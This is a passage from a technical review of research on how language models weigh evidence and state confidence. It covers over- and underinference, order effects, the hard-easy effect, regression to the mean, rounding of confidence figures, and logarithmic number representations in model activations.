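Nine levels are enough to look for a switch from overinference to underinference, but finding one here would mean little. The response is too strong at 25%, and Bayes' rule requires an unlimited shift at 100%, so any finite response must fall short by then. Guo and colleagues also measured how often each model chose the answer, which may differ from the model's confidence in that answer. This makes the sizes of the shifts hard to interpret, but it can't explain shifts in the wrong direction.

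Training may create this habit. Guo and colleagues rewarded a small transformer for choosing the hinted answer, whether or not the hint's source was informative. Afterwards, it followed hints that carried no information. The researchers lacked the training records to check whether the same thing had happened to Qwen or Gemma.

Models also differ widely in how much they defer to advice. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), SmolLM3-3B behaved as if every suggestion were fully credible, GPT-4o-mini resisted even correct suggestions, and Qwen3-4B was more selective.

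### Laboratory data

When the evidence is laboratory data, there is no adviser for a model to defer to. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose experiments over ten rounds. In one task, the models looked for the best combination of solvent, ligand, base, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction, and saw the results after each round. GPT-5-mini read the models' written reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to belong to the best combination.

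Akke and colleagues tested for overreaction without knowing the correct beliefs, using the movement test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to betting markets. They added a second test, based on the same principle, which checks whether high beliefs tend to fall and low beliefs tend to rise.

Errors in GPT-5-mini's readings can look like overreaction, just as noise in market prices can, so Akke and colleagues estimated the noise and removed its effect. They tested this correction on a simulated Bayesian whose beliefs they could read only with noise. The simulated Bayesian at first appeared to overreact, with excess movement of 0.024, but the correction brought the excess close to zero.

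Even after this correction, all five models overreacted on every dataset in the analysis. They did so whether the prompt named the chemicals, gave only their properties, or disguised the task as a choice among unrelated things such as cars and animals, which means chemical knowledge can't be the main cause.

Beliefs moved about three times as far in the first revision as in later ones. A model starts with only background knowledge, which the first results largely replace. By the later rounds its belief already rests on data, so new results change it less and the updates are better calibrated, although some overreaction remained in every round. A Bayesian also tends to learn most at the start, so a large first revision isn't necessarily an error.

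A few noisy results from a large set of possible experiments are weak evidence, so this overreaction fits the human tendency to overinfer from weak evidence. Akke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models overreacted to weak signals in abstract tasks. But they found overreaction only on average. They didn't vary the strength of the evidence, and the round doesn't indicate that strength the way the time left in a basketball game does.

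*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* measures overreaction against known results. Models estimated the probability that a biological hypothesis was true, for example that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell. They saw up to sixteen results from related experiments, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. The researchers sorted the revisions into five groups by size and compared them with whether the hypotheses were true. If revisions are the right size, an increase of 1 in a model's stated log-odds should correspond to an increase of 1 in the actual log-odds that the hypothesis is true.

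The slope of that relationship was below 1 for every model. It was 0.13 for Qwen3-30B without written reasoning, whose revisions were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had higher slopes, but neither matched the 0.89 of a Qwen3 model trained to give accurate probabilities on this task. Before that training, the models gave the hypotheses too low a probability on average, even though they overreacted to individual results.

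The five groups sort evidence by the size of the model's revision, not by its true strength, so they don't test for a switching point. When a model's estimates are noisy, many of its largest revisions are ones in which it overestimated the evidence, and the slope falls below 1 even if the estimates are right on average. An observer who corrected properly for the noise would have a slope near 1 while still overinferring from weak signals and underinferring from strong ones. Slopes as low as 0.13 therefore suggest that models correct too little for noise or that their estimates are too high throughout, and neither is the error that Augenblick and colleagues describe.

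### Order effects and bad news

When evidence arrives in pieces, their order can matter as well as their strength. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, split transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how strongly each piece supported guilt, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. Six models then acted as the court without seeing the ratings. They received the evidence in three rounds, with the pieces that most favored conviction either first or last.

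Under Bayes' rule, the order makes no difference once all the evidence is in. The models nevertheless convicted more often when the strongest evidence for guilt came first, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. (The gap in the first round, 87% against 22% for GPT-5, isn't an order effect, because the models had seen different evidence by then.)

Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a primacy bias, in which an early commitment leads models to discount later evidence. But they also report that convictions fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, which doesn't look like discounting. If the weak evidence still pointed to guilt, convictions should not have fallen. A model would make this mistake if it averaged the strengths of the pieces of evidence instead of adding them.

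If models give later evidence less weight and the strongest evidence always comes last, they will seem to underinfer from strong evidence, so an order effect can be mistaken for a switching point. This bias toward earlier evidence can be small, and was only about 0.23 in log-odds in one of the trained biology models. Long interactions may have a larger effect. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B moved by about the right amount early in repeated games and by too little later.

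In the trial study, large models' probabilities correlated moderately with approximate Bayesian probabilities calculated from the rated strength of the evidence. This correlation doesn't show whether the models gave weak evidence too much weight or strong evidence too little. The study could have used the ratings to look for a switching point between overinference and underinference.

Some models also respond more to bad news than to good. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave models matched evidence that an intensive-care patient's breathing was getting worse or better. Evidence of worsening had the larger effect. When they adjusted for how much room each estimate had to move, the difference persisted for moderate and strong evidence. The adjustment matters because nothing can raise a probability that a model already reports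 as 100%, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out.

Raising the patient's prior risk from 10% to 90% while holding the current evidence fixed moved estimates by 26.2 percentage points. The prior risk should have some influence, since it may summarize earlier evidence. Judging whether 26.2 points is too much or too little would require knowing how strong the current evidence is.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Expectation Signals*, found a similar imbalance in economic forecasts. Playing a householder who expected income growth of 3%, GPT-4o raised the forecast to 7.0% after good personal and national news and cut it to −5.0% after bad news. The news was always given as +5% or −5%. If GPT-4o interpreted these figures as growth rates rather than changes in growth, a larger revision after bad news would be reasonable, because −5% is further from 3% than +5% is. When the two kinds of news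 conflicted, GPT-4o gave more weight to the personal news.

*DERELAB* (2026) reports that models favored existing beliefs in puzzles where new facts and exceptions could overturn an earlier conclusion. The bias was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. This seems to contradict Gemma's excessive response to opposing advice. One possible explanation is that models defer to an adviser but resist a new fact in a puzzle.

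### Whether strength varied enough to show a crossing

| Study | Levels of strength | Standard for the right size | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Two | None | Direction of the response only |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Six, from 50% to 100% accuracy | Stated accuracy | A crossing in principle, but the main ratios pool all six |
| Guo and colleagues | Nine, from 0% to 100% accuracy | Stated accuracy | A crossing in principle, but deference could cause it |
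| Li and colleagues, source reports | Two, 55% and 95% accuracy | Depends on an assumption about the source's errors | No crossing |
| Akke and colleagues | Not varied | Consistency over time | Average overreaction |
| *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* | Five groups, sorted by the model's own revisions | Known experimental results | Average overreaction |
| Cheng and colleagues | Graded by another model | Approximate Bayesian probabilities | A crossing in principle, but they report correlations |
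| Zeng and Zhang | Includes moderate and strong | None | A difference between good and bad news |
| Wang and Liu | One | None | Relative weights of two sources |

A better test could keep the design of the advice experiments but replace the adviser with a medical test or sensor whose error rate is known. The model would receive one reading in a new conversation and state its confidence as a percentage. The readings would need to favor each answer equally often, and some instruments would need to be wrong more often than right. If the model misperceives the strength of evidence, its errors should be the same size in log-odds for both answers, and it should move away from the answer given by an instrument that is usually wrong, whereas a model that defers to the instrument should always move toward the answer it gives.

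## Stated confidence on easy and hard questions

Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues documented this hard-easy effect in a preregistered study of eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Their tests show how much stated confidence changes with the chance of being right, although they do not give the models any evidence to weigh.

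### Eleven models on six question sets

SciQ contains four-option science questions, BoolQ has true-or-false trivia, SAT-EN has reading questions from a US college admission test, and LSAT-AR has five-option logic puzzles from the law school admission test. In HaluEval, the model receives a question and an answer, which is false about half the time, and states only how likely that answer is to be right. In the sixth set, LifeEval, the model predicts a person's age at death.

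Overall, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The table gives the average of the eleven models on each set.

| Question set | Questions | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 995 | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | 173 | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | 2,503 | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.4 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.4 |
| LifeEval | 751 | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
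| HaluEval | 1,790 | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |

If the six sets had equal weight, average confidence would be about 80% and average accuracy about 73%, so the headline figures depend on the mix of questions. The differences between sets are more informative. Accuracy on the first four ranged from 59% to 96%, while confidence stayed between 82% and 92%.

The logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Four models (o3, DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) solved about 96% of them and stated 94% confidence on average. The other seven solved 37% of the same puzzles and stated 78% confidence.

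HaluEval's 52% is the share of ready-made answers that were true. It doesn't measure difficulty, because it would be the same for a model that spotted every false answer. Average confidence of 69% therefore shows a bias toward accepting the answers, which was extreme in Claude Sonnet 4 (96%) and almost absent in o3 (54%). The prompt may have contributed to this bias by telling each model that the answer was its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested this kind of framing by putting the same answer in either the model's message or the user's, and found that models were overconfident in answers presented as their own.

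### LifeEval

LifeEval avoids most of these complications, because the researchers can calculate the correct confidence for every guess. If a person of known sex has reached age a and the model guesses death at age g, the chance that the guess is within r years of the truth (r is 1, 5, 10 or 20) is

P(within r years) = Σ from i = g − r to g + r of (chance of surviving from age a to age i) × qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age, taken from US Social Security tables. The chance of surviving to age i is the product of (1 − qⱼ) over ages j from a to i − 1. Each guess receives this probability as its score, instead of a hit or a miss.

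The best possible guesses would have scored 56.8% on average. Reasoning models scored 54.2% and chat models 52.8%, so most of the guesses were sensible. The models' stated confidence was much less sensible. It averaged 34.2% with a margin of one year, when the correct figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% with a margin of 20 years, when the correct figure was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as 1 minus the score of the best possible guess, and estimate a coefficient for how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. For a model that guesses well, a coefficient of 0 means that confidence falls exactly as fast as the chance of success, and a coefficient of 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. The average was 0.168 for the five reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models, so when the chance of success fell by 10 points, reasoning models lowered their confidence by about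 8 points and chat models by about 3. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly changed with difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's coefficient was 0.053.

Memory may explain part of the reasoning models' advantage. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check responses for signs that a model was recalling specific figures from the life tables. It found strong signs in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. Among responses with no such signs, the average coefficients were almost unchanged, at 0.197 and 0.728. But these three models each had only 35 to 45 responses without signs of recall, and o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412. The evidence is firmer for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a coefficient of 0.177 on 692 such responses, and for Claude Sonnet 4, which had 0.264 on 483.

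### Why a hard question is not a weak signal

LifeEval's results are easier to compare with the card task in log-odds.

| Margin | Correct chance | Log-odds | Stated confidence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.6% | −2.24 | 34.2% | −0.65 |
| 20 years | 92.0% | 2.44 | 80.5% | 1.42 |
| Change | | 4.68 | | 2.07 |

Between the two margins, stated confidence moved about 0.44 units for each unit it should have moved. This figure is rough because it comes from two averages. These combine models that responded almost correctly with others that barely responded, and the log-odds of an average probability differ from the average of the log-odds.

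The hard-easy effect differs from people's errors with weak and strong signals, although the two look similar, because a 9.6% chance of success gives the model strong grounds to expect failure. Measured from 50%, the correct strength is 2.24 against success, but the models' answer implies only 0.65, a weight of 0.29. At 20 years the weight is 0.58. Both weights are below 1, so the models understated strong evidence in both directions.

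The same error would have counted as underconfidence if the researchers had asked for the chance of missing by more than a year. The correct answer would then have been 90.4%, and a model that answered consistently would have said 65.8%. LifeEval shows that stated confidence is compressed toward the middle of the scale. This compression could be in the belief itself or in how the model reports it on the response scale.

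The two explanations predict different answers when the correct chance of success is near 50%. If it is 45%, an observer who overinfers from weak evidence should answer below 45%, because the slight evidence against success seems stronger than it is. A straight line through the two log-odds points in the table instead predicts an answer of 56%. LifeEval's middle margins probably include such cases, and sorting the answers by the correct chance of success would show which prediction holds.

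Two-option questions with accuracy near 50% are a fairer comparison with the card task, because a model with little evidence should state confidence only slightly above 50% on them. BoolQ has two options, but the models answered 82% of its questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 92%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.5. Log-odds of 1.5 would match their accuracy, so the weight is about 1.7, whereas people underinfer from single cards of that strength. However, BoolQ's average combines easy and hard questions, and the strength of the evidence on each one is unknown.

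Even when a model scores 50% on a two-option test, its evidence on each question might not be weak. It could have strong but misleading knowledge about half of the questions and strong, correct knowledge about the rest. Life tables could solve this problem too. An experimenter could describe two people and ask which will live to the greater age. For two men aged 60 and 62, the correct probability for either man is close to 50%, while for a woman of 95 and a man of 30, the correct probability for the woman is well above 90%.

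### Regression to the mean

Some psychologists regard much of the human hard-easy effect as a statistical artifact. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalyzed three studies and found that the same answers looked underconfident when the analysis started from the objective probabilities and overconfident when it started from the stated ones. A model that adds random error to accurate judgments produced both results.

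A small example shows how. Suppose a forecaster has a 60% chance of being right on half of the questions and an 80% chance on the rest. Each stated confidence is 10 points too high or 10 points too low, equally often, so the forecaster says 50% or 70% on the first kind of question and 70% or 90% on the second. The errors cancel out within each kind. Now sort the answers by stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Share of answers that are right | Apparent error |
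|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 points underconfident |
| 70% | 70% | None |
| 90% | 80% | 10 points overconfident |

Errors push the highest reports up and the lowest ones down, so the correct values are closer to the average than the reports are. This effect is called regression to the mean.

Sorting by accuracy creates a hard-easy effect in a similar way. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) describes someone who has a 75% chance of being right on every question and always says so. By luck, this person gets 80% on one test and 70% on another. The person then looks underconfident on the first test, which seems easy, and overconfident on the second, which seems hard. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so good luck makes a test look easier and also lowers the person's measured overconfidence on it, while bad luck does the reverse.

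The limits of the scale also pull the average report toward the middle, because reports can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the correct figure is 95% and errors are again 10 points either way, the reports are 85% and 100%, and their average of 92.5% is too low. If the correct figure is 5%, the reports are 0% and 15%, and their average of 7.5% is too high.

Juslin and colleagues corrected seventeen of their own human data sets for chance variation in accuracy and for the limits of the confidence scale. Before the corrections, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each additional point of accuracy. Afterwards it fell by 0.20, with a margin of error of 0.27, so little clear evidence of a hard-easy effect remained. Across 130 data sets, they also compared questions drawn at random from a defined domain with questions that researchers had selected in other ways. Average confidence was 73% on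 both kinds, but accuracy was 72% on the random questions and 64% on the others, which probably contained more trick questions. Question selection could also inflate measured overconfidence on any AI benchmark whose designers keep the questions that models get wrong.

The artifact explanation has critics, and *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?* (2000) is a direct reply to Erev and colleagues.

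LifeEval rules out most of these artifacts. Luck can't affect accuracy, because the score is a calculated probability. The researchers sorted the questions by difficulty, which they set in advance, and not by the models' reports, so errors that cancel out would leave the average report correct at each margin.

The ends of the scale still matter, but they could explain the averages only if the errors were implausibly large. With equal errors in both directions, as in the examples above, each report would have to be off by 59 points at the one-year margin and by 31 points at the 20-year margin. This explanation is harder to dismiss for reasoning models alone. Their average coefficient of 0.168 is no larger than the 0.22 that Juslin and colleagues attributed to the ends of the scale in people, although the models and people used different scales.

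The cause of the compression is unclear even when the true probabilities are known. Michael and colleagues suggest that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, but noise that averages out can't move the average by 25 points. Two other possible explanations would produce the same averages. A model with only imprecise information about its chances might shift its estimate toward a typical value, as the observers in Augenblick and colleagues' theory do, or it might have learned to give "about 75%" in most situations.

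### Rounding and the ceiling

Habit seems to play a large part in the confidence levels that models state. On LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' stated confidences and 61.1% of the reasoning models' were multiples of 5, compared with about 21% of the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 18%, showed no preference for multiples of 5, while Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B gave only multiples of 5. Where token probabilities were available, fewer than 1% were multiples of 5, so the rounding is specific to the written numbers.

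Rounding matters most for weak evidence. When a card warrants 52.5% confidence, a model that answers in multiples of 5% can give 50%, which is a weight of 0, or 55%, which is a weight of 2. Rounding 98% up to 100% also turns strong evidence into certainty, which has infinite log-odds.

Many models also report confidence near the top of the scale. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, cite earlier studies in which models usually gave figures between 80% and 100% when asked directly for their confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions but answered only 57% of them correctly.

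If a model's stated confidence is always 95%, its overconfidence rises by one percentage point for each point that its accuracy falls. It therefore shows a hard-easy effect regardless of how well it weighed the evidence.

Training can shift a model from mostly stating one confidence level to mostly stating two. Cacioli trained Gemma to state confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers to a question were right. On 1,000 new questions, it stated 5% confidence for 494 and 95% for 498. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. The model had learned to separate answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong, but it still looked underconfident when it stated 5% and overconfident when it stated 95%.

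Stated confidence that stays near its maximum is least accurate on hard tests. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gave small models the ten-option questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test. Gemma 3 4B got 15.7% right, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 78 points, compared with 50 for its token probabilities. The worst cases were questions where the token probabilities were spread over several options but the model still stated high confidence.

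### Questions that are obviously hard

Models don't always become overconfident as questions get harder. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave fifteen models 200 private four-option questions of four types: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, particular words in well-known books, and facts the model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

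On the unknowable questions, the high-performing models tended to state 25%, the level of a random guess, but were right more often than that, so they were underconfident where they had the least information. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. These results go against a simple hard-easy effect, though the prompt mentioned the random-guess level, which may have helped the models choose 25%. LifeEval's prompt gave no such figure for a one-year margin.

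Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, nearly always stated a confidence either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, with little relation to its accuracy. It was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions. Its Brier score was 0.367, about twice as bad as guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question.

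*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment, suggests that models judge difficulty only coarsely. Models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each task. Their ratings identified the very hardest tasks but barely tracked their success on the rest. Adding a red herring did the most damage on tasks they had rated easy.

### Comparison with people

Xu and colleagues found that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B changed less with question difficulty than people's did. They tested the models on physics, chemistry and biology at high school, college and expert level, and compared the results with quiz data from Moore and Healy, who had asked people to estimate their own scores. Both the people and the models overestimated their scores when the questions were hard and underestimated them when the questions were easy.

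The comparison is loose because Xu and colleagues couldn't obtain the original questions. Don Moore, who worked on both the human quiz study and LifeEval, has since given people and models the same task of guessing how other people answered a survey. The Social Science Prediction Platform collected forecasts of the result until November 30, 2026.

The pattern also depended on how researchers asked for confidence. When GPT-4o answered a question and stated its confidence together, it averaged 77% confidence on one set of open-ended questions and got 74% right. On a harder set, it averaged 87% confidence and got 31% right. Xu and colleagues then had it estimate how many questions in a group it could answer, and collected the answers separately. It estimated 75% for the first set and got 74% right, and estimated 25% for the harder set and got 36% right.

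This method doesn't always help. On college biology, where Llama 3 70B got 90% right, it raised calibration error from 1.4 points to 17.1. But the large change in GPT-4o's figures is evidence that the model could report more about the difficulty of hard questions than its usual confidence reflected. If it had misperceived a signal and carried that error into both kinds of question, its figures would not have changed so much.

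### Results from 2026

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, shows how little confidence varied among models at the start of 2026. Scale AI calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence, using a root-mean-square average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy. An encyclopedia entry on *Humanity's Last Exam* gives its figures for February 2026:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
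|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 84 |

If the calibration errors all came from overconfidence of about the same size, adding a model's accuracy to its calibration error gives roughly its average confidence. That sum stays between 80% and 96% across the models, while their accuracy varies tenfold. Mistakes in the answer key would make the models look more overconfident than they are, and the research organization FutureHouse has estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

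Models from the second half of the year differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, and almost all its confidence ratings were between 90% and 100%. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of ratings and was close to calibrated, though it became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

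Results on long programming tasks are similarly mixed. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated how their finished programs would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 points on average and often predicted about 80% whatever the result. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than 10 points, and predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The difference may partly reflect the procedure, because the older models estimated their scores in the same turn as the work, while Opus 5 did so in a separate turn.

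On research-level proofs, some models were not very overconfident. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested models on 398 problems in theoretical computer science and compared their stated confidence with whether an automated verifier accepted each proof. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol had 18.1% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of 10.8 points. One setting lower, it had 15.6% accepted and an error of 4.3 points. GPT-5.5 had larger errors, of 17 to 19 points. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of only about 2 points, but the verifier accepted only 2% of its proofs, so it could have achieved that error by stating very low confidence every time.

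Calibration error doesn't measure how well a model's stated probabilities distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this with open conjectures in geometric analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, gave each a probability, and attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure 71% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. It is harder to judge whether the probabilities were too high, because the model selected the conjectures using its own estimates. If those estimates were noisy, the selected ones would include more overestimates than underestimates, so regression to the mean would make the model look overconfident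 even if its estimates for all conjectures were right on average.

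## Whether language models represent quantities with human-like noise

Augenblick and colleagues' explanation requires an observer to have an imprecise estimate of a signal's strength and an expectation about how strong such signals usually are. A model could answer 55% after a weak card and 90% after a strong one without having either, and its errors would then need another explanation. Nobody seems to have measured either directly in language models, but researchers have studied how models represent ordinary numbers and how well they estimate ordinary quantities.

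### Weber's law and scalar variability

Someone who can barely tell 10 dots from 12 can also barely tell 100 dots from 120. The smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to the quantity, which psychologists call Weber's law. Dividing that difference by the quantity gives the Weber fraction, which is 0.2 in this example and smaller for someone who can tell closer quantities apart.

Scalar variability is a related regularity in which the spread of repeated estimates grows in proportion to the number being estimated. If a person's guesses for 20 dots are typically off by 3, guesses for 200 dots are typically off by about 30. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) notes that people are nearly error-free with up to four items, and that this pattern holds beyond four.

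Both regularities follow if the brain represents quantities on a logarithmic scale with the same amount of noise everywhere. On that scale, 10 and 12 are as far apart as 100 and 120, and an error of fixed size corresponds to a fixed percentage of the quantity. The log-normal version of Augenblick and colleagues' theory makes the same assumption about evidence, so errors in perceived strength grow in proportion to S. Their general argument requires only some noise in perceived strength, so an observer without scalar variability could still overinfer from weak signals and underinfer from strong ones.

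### Compressed number representations

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences, recorded the activations of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B at each number, and measured the distance between the activations for every pair. In the upper half of both models' layers, the difference between the two numbers' logarithms always described this distance better than the plain difference did. At Llama's best layers, the difference in logarithms accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14% to 32% for the plain difference. Durations and lengths gave similar results.

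Compression alone causes no errors, because anyone can convert a noise-free logarithm back into the original number. Cacioli therefore also tested the models' behavior by asking questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the numbers differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the usual human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers than on their ratio. Both models performed at chance level when comparing durations and lengths, perhaps because the questions mixed units such as minutes and hours.

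It is also unclear whether the models use the compressed scale to compare numbers. Cacioli shifted Llama's activations along the direction that encodes magnitude and compared the effect with that of a shift in a random direction. The effect was about four times as large at an early layer, but only 1.2 times as large at the later layer where the spacing was closest to logarithmic.

### Noise that doesn't grow as expected

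In a follow-up, Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured how much the activations for each number varied across the five sentences. He fitted

spread = constant × nᵃ

where n is the number, and took a = 1 as the prediction of scalar variability. Along the direction that encodes magnitude, the average exponent was −0.19 in Llama, −0.21 in Mistral and −0.09 in a version of Llama without instruction training. With an exponent of −0.19, the spread at 1,000 is about a quarter of the spread at 1. Cacioli concludes that these models share the compressed scale of biological number systems but lack their noise.

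The contrast with animals is probably smaller than this suggests. If the scale is logarithmic, a constant spread on it means errors proportional to the number, so scalar variability corresponds to an exponent of 0, not 1. An exponent of −0.19 would mean that errors in the number itself grow as n^0.81, somewhat less than proportionally. When Cacioli removed each sentence's average effect and measured the spread in all directions, the exponents were between −0.005 and −0.009, so the spread was practically constant.

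A more basic difficulty is that this spread isn't random. A model given the same sentence twice computes essentially the same activations, so the spread measures how much the surrounding words change the representation of a number. The spread had a correlation of about 0.84 with how often the number appears in text. Cacioli suggests this is because common numbers occur in more varied contexts.

Human-like noise in representing numbers wouldn't by itself produce the errors that the log-normal theory predicts in the card task. The strength S of a spade in that task is the difference between two logarithms, such as ln 177 − ln 160. If every logarithm were equally noisy, the error in S would be the same size for a strength of 0.1 as for a strength of 3, whereas under the log-normal theory it grows with S. An observer with equal noise on every logarithm would also often get the direction of the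 weakest cards wrong. A model could avoid that mistake by comparing the digits, which Llama did correctly 99.9% of the time, and still judge the size of the ratio only roughly.

### Small quantities too high, large ones too low

Fermi problems are questions about quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the attendees of a conference drank. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 of these problems from fifteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. All fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at about two million (10^6.3).

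With both the error and the true answer measured in powers of ten, the estimated slope of the error against the true answer ranged from −0.21 to −0.48. At a slope of −0.3, a model that is accurate on average at two million would estimate a quantity of 2,000 as about 16,000 and a quantity of two billion as about 250 million. These slopes correspond to a β between 0.52 and 0.79 in the power function that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to perceived signal strength. Their card experiments gave a β between 0.56 and 0.76.

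However, the trend explained only a small part of the models' errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič separated each model's average error on each question from the variation among its repeated answers. The trend accounted for a median of 17% of the variance in those average errors (range 6% to 29%). After they removed the trend, different models still tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Mistakes in the answer key can't explain much of this, because removing the suspect questions changed the average errors by only about 5%.

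The trend looks like shrinkage toward a typical value, but the models don't seem to shrink their estimates enough. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line predicting the true answer from a model's estimate, the slope was below 1, so the best correction would move the estimates even closer to the middle. The oversized revisions in the biology forecasts described earlier may reflect the same problem.

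Models may shrink their estimates of quantities toward a typical value without doing the same for the strength of evidence. A Fermi estimate concerns the size of something in the world, and a model may have learned typical sizes from its training text. The strength of a signal depends on how the signal relates to two hypotheses, and models may not estimate it separately. Expecting quantities to be around two million also doesn't give a model a typical value for S. To look for a connection, researchers could give the same models both tasks and check whether those that shrink their quantity estimates most also respond least to differences in signal strength.

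### More noise and a stronger pull

The theory predicts that a noisier estimate will move further toward the expected value. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) is the closest test of this on models. Nine models estimated quantities such as the ratio of two line lengths or the position of a marker on a line, from text, images or both. They had access to earlier trials and their own earlier answers. Llama 4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios, for example, drifted toward the middle of the range it had been given, as people's do.

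Ma and colleagues described each estimate as a weighted average of the true value and a fixed expectation. They made five changes that should increase the weight on the expectation. Two blurred the images, two altered the instructions, and one lengthened the visible history. More accurate models generally changed their weights in the predicted direction more often. A deliberately misleading range increased the errors, which is good evidence that models take an expectation from context.

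The evidence about noise is weaker. Only two of the five conditions, the blurring ones, made the input less precise, and the overall score combines all five. One of the altered instructions told the model to behave like a Bayesian observer. The scoring also counted an unchanged weight as a success and ignored the size of any change. The task was to estimate lengths and positions, so the results don't show whether models treat noisy evidence about a hypothesis in the same way.

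### What counts as noise in a model

The most visible noise in a model's answers comes from sampling, the random choice of each token according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so sampling adds no noise.

Stated confidence also varies with the wording of the prompt. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers to 100 trivia questions fixed and asked models for their confidence in them, using differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Near 50%, a 4-point change is 0.16 in log-odds, which is more than the strength of the weak card.

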